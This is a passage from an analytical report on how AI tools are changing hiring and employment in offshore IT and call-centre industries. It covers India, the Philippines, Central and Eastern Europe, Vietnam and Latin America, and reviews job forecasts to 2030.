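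The same respondents said AI had raised demand for software developers and analysts. ICRIER found that, across 14 occupations, those most exposed to AI tended to have the strongest growth in demand, which surprised the researchers. They read this as a sign that AI makes skilled technical staff more valuable, but accept that companies may be using AI most where they already had the most work. The complaints about entry-level programming suggest that the extra demand is for developers with some experience.

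OpenAI supported the study, and the idea came out of discussions with its staff. The subtitle, *This Time Is No Different*, and the report's argument that AI will create more jobs in the long run suit a company that sells AI. The finding that 65% of firms are hiring less because of AI is somewhat more credible because it doesn't suit OpenAI. Of the same firms, 27% expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next two years, 28% expected growth and 44% expected no major change. Managers also have reasons to blame AI for hiring cuts they made because clients were spending less.

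### The household survey behind "employment is still growing"

ICRIER concludes from the Periodic Labour Force Survey, the Indian government's large household survey, that total employment has kept growing. ICRIER's own questions could not measure total employment. The government survey put employment in computer programming, consultancy and related work at 3.8 million in 2021–22 and 5.2 million in 2023–24. Employment in information services grew from 731,000 to about 810,000 over the same period. Within the two industries, the number of software developers and analysts rose, while the numbers of IT managers and user-support technicians fell.

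These figures end before coding agents came into general use and more than a year before the survey began. They are also hard to reconcile with employers' reports. The household survey shows 1.4 million more jobs in programming and consultancy over two years, but the five largest suppliers had only about 17,000 more staff in March 2024 than in March 2022. Small companies, GCCs and firms serving Indian customers probably account for some of the difference. Sampling error may also contribute, because few Indian households include an IT worker.

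ICRIER also examined the accounts of about 750 IT firms. Their average wage bill rose from ₹644 crore in 2020–21 to ₹1,190 crore in 2024–25, and from 37% to 49% of revenue. Some of this increase may reflect pay rises rather than extra staff, since suppliers raised pay heavily during the hiring boom. Growth in the wage bill also slowed, from 23% in 2022–23 to 9% in 2024–25.

Nasscom's estimate that the industry's workforce grew by 2.3% in FY26 is more recent and supports ICRIER's conclusion better than ICRIER's own figures do.

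### Thirteen listed firms

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (July 2026) uses headcount and revenue data from 13 listed Indian suppliers for FY2010 to FY2025. It scores each company on how much of its business AI language models could affect, using published occupation ratings weighted by the company's lines of business. It then compares how hiring changed after 2022 at high-scoring and low-scoring companies.

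Average annual net hiring at the exposed firms fell from 8.3% of staff to 3.1%, while engineering firms with low exposure scores stayed near 7.7%. After controlling for permanent differences between companies and for industry-wide good and bad years, the statistical model finds that each additional standard deviation of exposure reduced net hiring by only 0.4 percentage points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Using only the more reliable headcount data increases the estimated effect almost tenfold, to 3.9 points, and makes it statistically significant.

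The estimate changes tenfold with the choice of data, which makes it a weak basis for a forecast. The panel has 180 yearly observations, but a company's exposure barely changes from year to year, so the study is effectively comparing 13 companies. One unusual company can change the result, and TCS employs far more people than any of the others. The usual tests of statistical significance also assume many more companies, and with only 13 they tend to produce too many false positives. The study's code includes a test designed for small numbers of companies and a version of the analysis that excludes TCS. Some of the headcounts are estimates.

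The model also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of customers' spending cuts after 2022. The low-exposure firms design products for carmakers and other manufacturers, while the high-exposure ones run systems for banks and retailers, and these customers cut spending at different times and by different amounts. Adding more companies of the same kind would not solve this problem.

Raymond and Dillon show that this can be badly misleading. They compared companies that eventually bought Copilot with those that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The adopters' hiring seemed to fall by about 10% and their headcount to rise by nearly 7%, but both results arose because the adopters had hired heavily in 2021 and then slowed down. The exposed Indian firms had an even larger boom, so the end of that boom probably explains part of their fall from 8.3% to 3.1%.

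### Job advertisements

India's technology job market is weak, but counts differ on which workers have suffered most. Rediff's *India Tech Hiring Near 6-Year Low* (2026) reports that the recruitment firm Xpheno counted 103,000 open technology jobs in January 2026, down 24% from 136,000 a year earlier. Openings peaked at 260,000 in early 2022. Sharma (2026) notes that openings for freshers were rising in January while those for senior staff fell.

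By June the pattern had reversed. People Matters reports that openings for people with up to two years' experience fell to 10,000, from 13,000 the month before, and were down 44% on a year earlier. The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026) reports that all openings fell 14% in a month and attributes this to changes in the American market, including uncertainty over H-1B visas. In another of Xpheno's monthly counts, also covered by People Matters, the largest yearly falls were 28% for "mid-junior" staff, 19% at entry level and 10% for mid-senior staff.

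IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) describes a different report from August, in which overall demand for technology work grew 10% in a year while entry-level IT roles eased. Most of these counts show entry-level openings falling, but the size of the fall varies widely by month.

Job advertisements also miss much graduate hiring, because large suppliers recruit many graduates through colleges, where a single round of offers can cover thousands of jobs. Colleges' placement rates would measure this hiring more directly, but each college reports its own rate and has an incentive to make it look good.

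Shinde (2026) reports in *AI Skills Drive IT Hiring Surge* that software development openings mentioning AI rose 138% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. Some of these must be ordinary developer jobs with AI added to the description.

Two studies of job listings come closer to isolating AI's effect. The World Bank found in October 2025 that listings in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgement had fallen by about 20% since ChatGPT's release, according to Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. That description fits call-centre and back-office work better than software engineering.

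Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite pattern in an earlier study of service-sector vacancies on India's largest jobs website. They found that rising demand for AI skills reduced employers' other vacancies and the pay they offered, most strongly in managerial and professional jobs involving complex analysis and communication. AI in those years mostly made predictions from data, so analysts and managers were the most likely to lose work to it, whereas today's tools write code and answer customers' questions.

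### Did the big firms lose 3% of their staff in 2026?

In October 2026 Xpheno reported that headcount at major Indian IT companies had fallen by 3% during the year (Mathrubhumi, *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026 as Exits Outpace New Hires*, 2026). A day later Business Standard reported that headcount at the five largest firms had risen by 16,055 between April and September.

The months before April explain part of the gap. The five firms added a net 17 people in the nine months to December 2025, People Matters reports, because gains at the other four offset a fall of 25,816 at TCS. Visit in Rajasthan's *Top five IT firms shed nearly 7k jobs in FY26* covers the full financial year, which implies a loss of about 7,000 between January and March 2026. After the later gain of 16,055, the firms had about 9,000 more people in September than at the start of the calendar year, a rise of 0.6%.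 A 3% fall would have meant losing about 46,000.

The two figures probably cover different groups of workers. Xpheno's seems to cover IT and engineering staff at leading firms, and may include companies outside the top five. If Xpheno counts public professional profiles, as Revelio does, it would also miss new graduates who have not yet listed their first employer. Revelio adjusts for such delays.

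The four suppliers that disclosed graduate hiring took on about 40,000 graduates between April and September. Without these graduates, the top five's gain of 9,000 employees becomes a loss of 31,000, or 2%. Also excluding graduates who joined between January and March would bring the loss closer to 3%.

If this explanation is right, the 3% is a poor measure of total headcount but a useful sign that the number of experienced engineers is shrinking. Audited company headcounts are still a better measure of the total.

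### Why hiring falls first

A company that needs slightly fewer people can reduce its headcount by not replacing some of those who leave. For example, a supplier with 1,000 staff and 13% annual attrition, about the current rate at the large firms, would lose about 130 people a year.

| Planned change in staff over the year | People it must hire | Hiring compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
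| +5% | 180 | – |
| +2% | 150 | –17% |
| 0% | 130 | –28% |
| –3% | 100 | –44% |
| –13% | 0 | –100% |

A supplier that goes from 5% growth to none cuts hiring by more than a quarter without dismissing anyone. The multinationals in Raymond and Dillon's study could cut hiring even further without dismissals. The average firm hired about 212 technical staff a year for a workforce of 823, so hiring 7.6% fewer left it 16 people, or 2%, smaller.

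Not every lost vacancy should be blamed on AI, because companies also hire fewer replacements when fewer staff leave. Infosys' attrition fell from 27.1% to 14.6% in the year to September 2023. To keep a workforce of 1,000 steady, it would have needed 271 hires a year at the first rate and 146 at the second, a 46% drop with no change in the amount of work. Fewer openings also make people less willing to resign, which further reduces the need for replacements.

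Dismissing people is also expensive, as TCS's severance bill showed, whereas leaving a post empty costs nothing up front. A manager who is unsure how good the tools will be next year can resume hiring within months, but would struggle to rehire an engineer who knew a client's system well. Raymond and Dillon point out that some of the hiring cuts may reflect managers' expectations of AI more than work it has already saved.

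Engineers who keep their jobs can still lose bargaining power over pay, because there are fewer vacancies elsewhere.

### Graduates and mid-career maintenance staff

Graduates lose out when companies hire fewer people because they don't already have jobs. The small fixes and simple tests that used to justify hiring them are also the tasks coding tools do best. Some graduates can still find other technical work. Raymond and Dillon estimate that junior hiring rose in all four roles that involve less coding, including cybersecurity and systems engineering, though the individual estimates are noisy.

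Unlike the multinationals, suppliers have a reason to keep hiring graduates, because they have a staffing pyramid to maintain. That may explain why TCS has recruited so many graduates while its experienced staff have dwindled.

Mid-career engineers who maintain old systems are at risk when the client renegotiates the price. A ten-person team at the illustrative supplier in the first section has six juniors at $8,000 a year, three mid-level engineers at $20,000 and one senior at $45,000. The team brings in $382,500, so a 12.5% price cut loses the supplier about $48,000. If AI saves 17.5% of the hours, the team needs roughly two fewer people. Removing two mid-level engineers saves $40,000, most of the loss, compared with $16,000 for two juniors.

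Replacing mid-level engineers with juniors works only if a junior with an AI agent can do the maintenance work. Mid-level engineers were valuable partly because they knew where things were in the client's code, which an agent can now search. But someone still has to notice when the agent's fix is wrong, so a supplier that removes too many experienced people may end up with system failures.

There is suggestive evidence that suppliers are doing this. More than 12,000 people in middle and senior management left TCS in the nine months to December 2025, according to a Times of India report cited by People Matters. That is about twice the number of people TCS said it had dismissed by October, so the total probably includes resignations and later dismissals. Many of the 12,000 were managers rather than maintenance engineers.

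HCLTech's Vijayakumar said in 2025 that higher productivity had released a good number of people and that "not all of them are readily redeployable". He explained that automation was meeting some of the demand for entry-level and lower-end skills, according to The Daily Brief by Zerodha's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*. An engineer who has spent ten years closing routine tickets may have mostly those skills. Raymond and Dillon's finding that experience protects people may not apply to such an engineer, because the experienced engineers in their study also design systems.

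In the ICRIER survey, however, more firms reported growth in mid-level jobs than a decline, and GCCs mostly want people with four to 12 years' experience. Many of those vacancies ask for AI, data or cloud skills that a maintenance engineer may not have, and few employers teach them on a large scale. Only 4% of the firms ICRIER surveyed had given AI training to more than half their staff in the past year, and about 40% had trained less than 10%.

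A maintenance engineer who loses a job also has to find the next one as an outside applicant, and outside hiring of experienced software engineers fell at the multinationals. An engineer in their late thirties with a home loan is less able than a graduate to accept an entry-level salary or move into another field.

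## How does the outlook differ in other offshore countries?

The Philippines looks more exposed to AI than India, though coding tools are a small part of the reason. Most of its service exports are phone support and office work, which chatbots and voice agents can take over, and these exports make up a larger share of the economy than in India. Central and Eastern Europe, Vietnam and Latin America sell mainly software, so coding agents affect most of what they export, but far fewer of their people depend on that work.

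### The Philippines

The Philippine industry earned about $40.3 billion in 2025 and employed about 1.89 million people, according to its trade association, IBPAP. That is roughly 8% of GDP and 4% of all jobs. In India, technology exports equal about 6% of GDP, and the whole industry provides about 1% of jobs.

Contact centres and BPM firms employ 1.68 million of those people, or 89%, according to contact-centre association figures reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The remaining 210,000 or so include all the software developers, so coding tools could directly affect at most one job in nine.

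Industry employment in the Philippines is still growing, but more slowly. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) puts job growth at 8.2% in 2023 and 4.4% in 2025, with 3.6% forecast for 2026. Revenue grew 9.2% in 2023 and 5% in 2025, with 5.3% forecast for 2026. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts job growth in 2025 at 3.7%, but that figure probably covers only contact centres and BPM, since they added 60,000 people to about 1.62 million.

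In July 2026 IBPAP lowered its outlook for 2028. The last column below divides revenue by jobs.

| | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.3bn | 1.89m | $21,300 |
| 2028, target set in 2022 | $59bn | 2.5m | $23,600 |
| 2028, new fast-growth scenario | $50.5bn | 2.14m | $23,600 |
| 2028, new slow-growth scenario | $43.3bn | 1.85m | $23,400 |

Revenue per worker is almost the same in all three forecasts, so IBPAP has mainly cut its estimate of how much work will arrive. Revenue per worker rises a little over 3% a year in both new scenarios, which means the number of jobs grows only if total revenue grows faster than that.

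This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because price cuts that match the hours saved leave revenue per worker unchanged, as at the Indian suppliers. A shortage of new clients would produce the same figures. Desiderio (2026), in *IT-BPM industry lowers outlook*, links the lower outlook to both AI and geopolitics. In the Straits Times article, the economist JC Punongbayan adds that the old target was very ambitious, since reaching 2.5 million jobs from the 2025 level would take growth of about 9.6% a year.

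The slow-growth scenario could mean a decline in employment. IBPAP's earlier target for 2026 was 1.97 million jobs (Ayeng, 2026, *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*). If the industry reaches that target and then falls to 1.85 million, it will have lost 120,000 jobs in two years, or about 3% a year.

### What voice agents could do to call centres

Most of the customer chat agents in the AI assistance study mentioned earlier worked in the Philippines. In the version published in 2025, agents using the AI resolved 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced agents gained the most.

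Resolving 15% more issues an hour means spending 13% less time on each. Voice agents and chatbots can go further and complete a call without a person. The illustrative table assumes that people handle the remaining calls in 13% less time, and shows how quickly the number of calls would have to grow over three years to keep everyone employed.

| Calls that software finishes alone | Staff hours needed for the same calls | Yearly growth in calls needed |
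|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 78% | 8.5% |
| 25% | 65% | 15.3% |

If the price per call holds steady, growth at 2025's rate of 5% would cover only the first row. Some centres already use assistants, so part of the 13% has already happened there. On the other hand, software tends to handle the easy calls, leaving people with longer ones. Cheaper support may also lead companies to offer more of it, but, as with maintenance, the volume probably won't rise much.

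Voice software is cheaper than call-centre workers for now. Revenue of $21,300 a worker comes to about 20 cents for each paid minute, assuming 1,800 hours a year, while the Indian price guides cited earlier imply about 4 to 9 cents a minute for a managed voice system. English-language systems for American clients may cost more, and Gartner's forecast for 2030 would make software more expensive than a ten-minute call handled in Manila, which costs about $2. The price guides and Gartner's forecast can't both be a good guide to the next four years, and falling model prices make the lower figure easier to believe for simple calls.

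### Hidden job losses and better-paid work

Philippine headcounts may also include employees who have no work. Employers can place staff on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports that about 400 Wipro employees in Cebu went on floating status late in 2025, and that workers accuse TTEC, an American call-centre company, of doing the same to at least 1,500. Former TTEC employees blame the loss of a Verizon contract, so AI may not have been a cause. Nobody seems to count floating workers nationally. If their number is rising, employment is weaker than IBPAP's totals suggest.

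The industry is responding by trying to sell more valuable work, which IBPAP's chief executive, Jack Madrid, calls a shift "from capacity to capability" (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Complex support, financial analysis and healthcare administration are often suggested. Omega Healthcare, for example, talks of doubling its Philippine staff from 2,500 to 5,000 in 2026.

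The Philippine industry also hopes to grow through GCCs. Desiderio (2026), in *IT-BPM industry sees revenue exceeding $50 billion by 2028*, links the optimistic revenue forecast to more of them opening, though IBPAP also worries about the supply of talent. According to Ammachchi, GCCs have created more than 20,000 jobs in the Philippines so far, about 1% of the industry's workforce, compared with two-fifths in India. Many people who could do skilled work leave for better pay abroad, which makes the shift to such work harder, according to economists and educators in Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026).

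American proposals to bring call centres home could also lead clients to postpone expansion, and any resulting hiring slump would be hard to distinguish from one caused by automation.

### Central and Eastern Europe

Engineers in Poland, Romania and Ukraine cost more than engineers in India, and they more often build products for clients than run clients' old systems. EPAM, the region's best-documented employer, is an American company whose founder came from Belarus. It built its engineering teams in Eastern Europe before expanding into India and Latin America.

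EPAM's *Fourth Quarter 2025* (2026) reports revenue of $5.46 billion and about 62,850 staff at the end of 2025. Operating costs were $4.94 billion, or about $78,600 per employee, compared with roughly $50,300 at Cognizant. The difference is partly because EPAM has a smaller share of its staff in India. The figures also include the costs of offices, sales staff and subcontractors.

High pay makes it easier to recover the cost of AI tools. At an illustrative $45,000 a year for an engineer in Poland, the heavy use described earlier pays for itself if output rises by 23%, compared with 64% at Indian staff costs. European suppliers therefore have more reason than Indian ones to give everyone the best tools, and their clients have more to gain from employing fewer people.

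EPAM has also long earned most of its revenue from time-and-materials contracts, so clients can save money by cutting hours without waiting for a contract renewal.

So far EPAM is growing at about the same rate as the big Indian companies, although their growth rates for July to September 2026 include acquisitions and EPAM's does not. EPAM's revenue for that quarter was $1.426 billion, up 2.5% excluding acquisitions and currency movements (EPAM, 2026). It grew 4.9% on the same measure in 2025, and in February it forecast 3–6% for 2026.

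At least one cause of the 2.4-point slowdown is unrelated to coding tools. Quartr's *EPAM Systems (EPAM) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports that EPAM's forecast included a one-point loss from a single large client of NEORIS, which EPAM bought in 2024 and which has a large Latin American business. That leaves about 1.4 points for AI price cuts, weak budgets and everything else.

**War costs are small in EPAM's accounts.** The company itemises its support for staff in and from Ukraine, so readers can compare these costs with other pressures on profit.

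| Share of EPAM's revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian support in Ukraine | 0.28% | 0.27% |
| Restructuring, mainly severance and office closures | 0.66% | 0.88% |
| Direct cost of delivering services, adjusted | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Operating margin, adjusted | 16.5% | 15.2% |

EPAM's adjusted margin excludes war and restructuring costs, but it still fell by more than a percentage point. Most of the fall came from delivery costs, which rose faster than revenue. Higher pay, lower prices or less profitable acquired businesses could each explain that. The accounts don't separate the three, and acquisitions supplied 9.2 of EPAM's 15.4 percentage points of revenue growth in 2025.

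Beyond raising costs, the war does greater damage because men of military age can't easily leave Ukraine, the army conscripts engineers, and clients hesitate to place critical work there. Ukraine's computer services exports fell from about $7.3 billion in 2022 to about $6.4 billion in 2024, according to the National Bank of Ukraine. AI can't be the main reason, because the fall came before coding agents were in general use. The 2024 exports were still about 3% of Ukraine's GDP.

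Poland shows the effect of rising costs more clearly. Business service centres there employed nearly 490,000 people in early 2025, about 3% of the country's workers, according to the trade association ABSL. Average pay across the economy rose by roughly 8–9% that year, though pay in IT may have risen less, and the zloty gained more than 10% against the dollar. An engineer in Kraków therefore became much more expensive for an American client, while the rupee was falling. If that client moves the job to Hyderabad, wages and exchange rates would be enough to explain the move without AI.

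Romania ended its income tax exemption for software workers in January 2025, which reduced take-home pay unless employers made up the difference. Any fall in Romanian hiring since then may therefore partly reflect the tax change as well as AI. ABSL's total for Poland includes accountants as well as programmers, but a comparison across the region would need figures for exported software jobs alone.

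### Vietnam

FPT, Vietnam's largest software exporter, passed $1 billion in annual revenue from foreign clients in 2023 and reached about $1.2 billion in 2024. Growth in that revenue slowed from 27% in 2024 to the mid-teens in 2025, still several times the rate at the large Indian suppliers. FPT's software arm has more than 30,000 people, so revenue per employee is at most about $40,000 a year, compared with about $51,000 at TCS.

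Like India's mid-sized suppliers, FPT can grow through a price slump by taking work from larger rivals. Its revenue of $1.2 billion is less than a twentieth of TCS's, so it needs only $180 million of new contracts to grow 15%. Even if AI cut its existing revenue by 3% a year, FPT would grow quickly as long as it kept winning bids. Its largest market is Japan, where companies face a shortage of engineers and have fewer Indian suppliers to choose from, partly because of the language.

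FPT is vulnerable because most of the work it sells is software development and testing, and much of its staff is young. It runs its own university, which gives it a steady supply of graduates but commits it to finding them work. Its low pay helps it win bids but makes heavy use of AI tools hard to justify, as in India.

National statistics are little help in estimating how many Vietnamese jobs are at risk. The government put the digital technology industry's revenue at about $150 billion in 2024, but most of that comes from phones and other electronics that foreign manufacturers assemble in Vietnam. FPT's foreign revenue is about 0.3% of GDP. Including other exporters would raise the sector's share, though probably not to a level close to India's.

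### Latin America

Latin American suppliers charge more than Indian ones and advertise working hours that overlap with their clients'. Buenos Aires is one or two hours ahead of New York, while Bengaluru is about ten hours ahead.

AI tools could make shared working hours more valuable. Requirements, design, release and management are the work in which people need to talk to each other. In the illustrative project used earlier, agents save no time on these tasks, so their share of hours rises from 25% to 35%. An agent that fixes a fault in an hour also makes it less appealing to have a team in Chennai fix it overnight. EPAM's purchase of NEORIS is consistent with suppliers wanting more people near American clients.

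Latin America's time zone does not always protect its jobs. Staff at Globant, which began in Argentina and is the region's best-known software exporter, fell from about 31,000 at the end of 2024 to about 29,000 in September 2025, while quarterly revenue was almost the same as a year earlier. Weak client budgets were probably the main cause, because Globant works mainly on new digital products, which are easier to postpone than maintenance.

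Like EPAM, Globant has mostly billed for time and materials. In 2025 it began selling subscriptions to teams of AI agents supervised by people. Subscribers pay for a monthly allowance of tokens instead of hours of work.

The sector is small relative to the region's economies. Argentina exported nearly $9 billion of knowledge-based services in 2024, under 2% of GDP, and that includes accounting, legal and other professional work.

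### Ranking the exposure

In the table, 1 means most exposed and an equals sign marks a tie. The contract column ranks how quickly clients can take the saving, so a region with more hourly billing ranks closer to 1. Some ranks are judgements based on a single company.

| | Share of work that is code | Hourly billing | Steepness of the staffing pyramid | Exports relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
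| Philippines | 5 | No comparable data | 1 | 1 (about 8%) |
| India | 4 | 3 (43% at Cognizant) | 2= | 2 (about 6%) |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 1= | 1= (EPAM) | 4= | 3 (about 3% in Ukraine) |
| Latin America | 1= | 1= (Globant) | 4= | 4 (under 2% in Argentina) |
| Vietnam | 1= | No comparable data | 2= | 5 (0.3% for FPT alone) |

Adding up the ranks would be misleading because the Philippines ranks last on code but still has the most to lose. It would rank first by a wide margin if the table had a column for work that voice agents can do.

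The pyramid column has the weakest evidence. Call centres have one team leader for perhaps 10 to 20 agents, which justifies the Philippines' first place, but the other ranks are based on the kind of work each region does. EPAM's results give the number of delivery staff, about 56,600, but not their seniority. IBPAP's headline figures don't show how much Philippine revenue comes from hourly billing, so they can't be used to work out how much of the saving clients have already taken.

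## How many jobs are there likely to be around 2030?

Nasscom counted 5.95 million people in the Indian technology industry in March 2026. By the same count, the industry will probably employ between 5 and 6 million in 2030, and a slow decline is more likely than growth or collapse. Published forecasts range from a gain of nearly 30% to the disappearance of the industry. The forecasters disagree mainly about how much work clients will order, which is also what earlier forecasters got wrong.

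### Forecasts of jobs

NITI Aayog has published the most detailed forecast. In its business-as-usual case, India's technology workforce falls from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. If government, companies and colleges act quickly on training and research, it expects 10 million. Customer service, which NITI Aayog counts separately, would go from 2–2.5 million to 1.8 million in the first case or 3.1 million in the second.

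The foreword mentions "up to 4 million new opportunities", but a later passage gives a gain of 2 million jobs by 2030. The 4 million is probably the difference between the two cases, 10 million jobs and 6 million. Reaching 10 million would be a gain of 2–2.5 million from 2023.

NITI Aayog's total of 6 million for 2031 and Nasscom's 5.95 million for 2026 count different people, because NITI Aayog includes programmers in every other industry. The similar totals therefore don't mean that employment in India will hold steady, and only the rates of change are comparable.

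Nasscom expects companies to keep adding staff but gave no number when it published its FY26 review, according to The Pioneer's *India FY26 tech revenues grow 6.1%, says Nasscom*. Adding 135,000 jobs a year, as in FY26, would bring the total to 6.49 million by March 2030. Nasscom represents the employers and has a reason to sound reassuring, but in November it warned that AI could shrink the traditional markets for software maintenance, infrastructure services and call centres (Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026)).

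Vinod Khosla, an American venture capitalist whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, said in February 2026 that IT and BPO services would disappear "almost certainly within the next five years" (Business Today's *'IT, BPO services will disappear in the next 5 yrs'* (2026)). At a summit in India the same week, he said outsourcing could be "gone by 2030" (Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). He gave no method for these forecasts, and he accepted that politics would slow AI down in some countries.

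### Turning work into jobs

A simple rule connects the amount of work to the number of people:

employment growth ≈ volume growth − growth in output per worker

Volume is the amount of work clients order, whatever they pay for it. If it grows 2% a year and each worker produces 4% more, employment falls by about 2%. (The exact figure is 1.02 ÷ 1.04 − 1, or −1.9%.)

The rule also works with growth in revenue and in revenue per worker, because a price change affects both equally. Suppose clients order 5% more work at prices 3% lower, and each worker produces 5% more. Revenue and revenue per worker both rise by 1.9%, so employment stays the same. When AI is lowering prices, it is easy to make the mistake of subtracting the 5% growth in output per worker from the 1.9% growth in revenue, which would show a 3% fall in jobs.

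NITI Aayog uses the revenue version. It assumes that IT services revenue will grow 3–9% a year and that revenue per full-time employee, which it calls "price-per-FTE", will grow 5–8% a year, because staff will use AI and be more senior on average. The table applies those ranges for eight years to 7.75 million jobs, the midpoint of NITI Aayog's 2023 figure.

| Revenue growth a year | Price per employee +5% | +6.5% | +8% |
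|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.6m | 5.9m | 5.3m |
| 9% | 10.5m | 9.3m | 8.3m |

The 6 million therefore comes from the slowest revenue growth and a middling rise in price per employee. Going from 7.75 million to 6 million in eight years is a fall of 3.15% a year:

1 − (6 ÷ 7.75)^(1/8) = 0.0315

Nasscom's count would be 5.2 million in March 2030 if it shrank at that rate from March 2026, and 6.8 million if it grew at the rate that leads to NITI Aayog's 10 million.

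The decline NITI Aayog describes is also behind schedule. Nasscom's count rose by 268,000 over FY25 and FY26. Even if NITI Aayog's wider count only held steady until 2026, it would have to fall 5% a year from then on to reach 6 million by 2031.

The weakest assumption is that price per employee will grow 5–8%. Revenue per worker rose 3.7% in FY26, held down by clients taking much of the saving from AI as lower prices. If the growth rate were 3.7% instead of 6.5%, and revenue still grew 3%, the 2031 total would be 7.3 million. But the large suppliers' revenue is growing more slowly than 3%. NITI Aayog may therefore have overestimated both price growth, which would make its jobs total too low, and revenue growth, which would make it too high. It also applies the result to technology staff in other industries, such as hospital programmers, whose work isn't sold to clients at a price per employee.

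### Shrinking without layoffs

A supplier with 13% attrition can shrink by 3.15% a year by replacing about 10 of every 13 people who leave. The large Indian suppliers shrank this way in the year to December 2023, when their combined headcount fell by about 4%, according to Crisil Ratings' *IT service cos stare at second successive year of muted revenue growth* (2024). The rating agency ICRA expects attrition of 12–13% in the near term (Outlook Business' *Indian IT Sector Forecasts 4-6% Revenue Growth in FY26*).

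An industry can't shrink as easily as one company, because many people who leave one supplier join another or a GCC and so stay in Nasscom's total. The table shows how fast the industry could shrink without layoffs if it recruited nobody from outside. The shares are illustrative.

| Staff leaving their employer each year | Share of leavers who stay in the industry | Fastest fall without layoffs |
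|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50% | 6.5% a year |
| 13% | 75% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 75% | 2.5% |

The true share of leavers who stay in the industry may be high. In the Taggd survey, 73% of GCCs' outside hires came from IT services firms or other GCCs. Attrition also falls when vacancies are scarce, as it did at Infosys after 2022. A 3.15% annual fall in jobs could therefore require some layoffs, even though companies report far higher attrition.

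New entrants would lose out even without layoffs. Suppose half of the people who leave an employer stay in the industry. On that assumption, the industry needed about 510,000 people from outside in FY26 to replace those who left it and add 135,000 jobs. If it were shrinking by 3.15% a year, it would need about 200,000, roughly 60% fewer. Many of the people not hired would be new graduates, who would not appear in layoff statistics.

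### Revenue forecasts

Brokers and rating agencies forecast revenue much more often than jobs, and most of them expect a weak FY27 followed by a recovery.

Crisil expects IT services revenue to grow 1–3% in FY27 and 2–4% in FY28, with little net hiring in either year, according to The Tribune's *Indian IT services growth to stay muted at 1-3% amid AI disruption*. These rates probably exclude currency effects, since Crisil also expects the rupee to lose 5–7% of its value in FY27 (IANS), which would push growth in rupees well above 3%. Brickwork Ratings forecasts 6% growth for FY27 (IANS's *Indian IT sector's revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026)). Brickwork's figures probably include GCCs and hardware, since its 6.1% for FY26 matches Nasscom's figure for the whole technology industry. That would explain much of the difference between the two forecasts.

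Like the suppliers BNP Paribas reported on, Nomura hopes for better growth in FY28, and it expects a larger benefit from AI work in FY29 (Webindia123). CLSA sees a possible turning point within 18–24 months of August 2026 and dollar revenue growth reaching mid- to high single digits by FY31 (Webindia123).

These forecasts imply fewer jobs than the word "recovery" suggests. If revenue per worker rises 2.5% a year, as it did at Infosys after allowing for trainees, Crisil's range for revenue growth in FY27 implies between a 1.5% fall in jobs and a 0.5% rise, consistent with its forecast of few net additions. Revenue growth of 5–8% would increase jobs by 2.4–5.4% a year, but CLSA doesn't expect such growth until around FY31, after the period in question. Crisil told an interviewer in July that hiring no longer follows revenue as closely as it used to (Deccan Chronicle's *Mass Hiring in the IT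 Sector a Thing of Past*).

Longer-term forecasts are more optimistic. The consultancy BCG expects the global services market to grow about 7% a year, from $1.6–1.7 trillion in 2025 to $2.2–2.4 trillion in 2030. According to Prokerala's *AI-led services likely to create $100-200 billion opportunity by 2030* (2026), BCG expects new AI-led services to add $300–400 billion and suppliers to lose about $200 billion of existing revenue. That loss is about 12% of the 2025 market, or 2.5% a year, which is close to the estimates of AI deflation for Indian suppliers.

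AI's net contribution is therefore only $100–200 billion of the roughly $650 billion of growth that BCG projects. For ordinary demand to supply the other $500 billion, it would have to grow about 5% a year, and the large Indian suppliers' 2026 results show no sign of that. BCG also says that most of the people who can deliver the new AI work are already on suppliers' payrolls, so the work could bring in revenue without adding many jobs.

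NITI Aayog's February 2026 study projects that the Indian industry's revenue will grow 5–7% a year to 2035. That would leave it $250–300 billion short of the government's target of $750–850 billion.

### What the fall in share prices measures

The Nifty IT index, which tracks shares in India's largest IT companies, was down 24% for the year by 8 June 2026 (Business Today's *TCS, HCL Tech, Infosys, Wipro among top IT losers* (2026)). By 1 July the sector's shares were heading for their worst year in 18 years (Business Today's *IT stocks set for worst performance in 18 years* (2026)). The index then rose 18% in October (EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026)).

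A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and profits and jobs can move in opposite directions. The illustrative supplier with 100 staff has revenue of $3.83 million and keeps $2.30 million after staff costs. If it cuts its prices by 12.5% and keeps all its staff, this surplus falls by 21% and investors would sell the shares. If it holds its prices and needs 17.5% fewer people, the surplus rises by 12%.

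Small changes in expected growth also have large effects on share prices. Under a standard formula, a company's value is next year's payout to shareholders divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect. With a required return of 10% and expected growth of 5%, the shares are worth 20 times the payout. If expected growth drops to 3.5%, they are worth 15.4 times the payout, a fall of 23%. The slump of early 2026 is therefore consistent with a cut of about 1.5 percentage points in investors' long-term growth forecast.

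It isn't consistent with Khosla's forecast. On the same assumptions, a company whose profits grew for five more years and then vanished would have lost about four-fifths of its value.

### How the forecasts of 2016 and 2017 turned out

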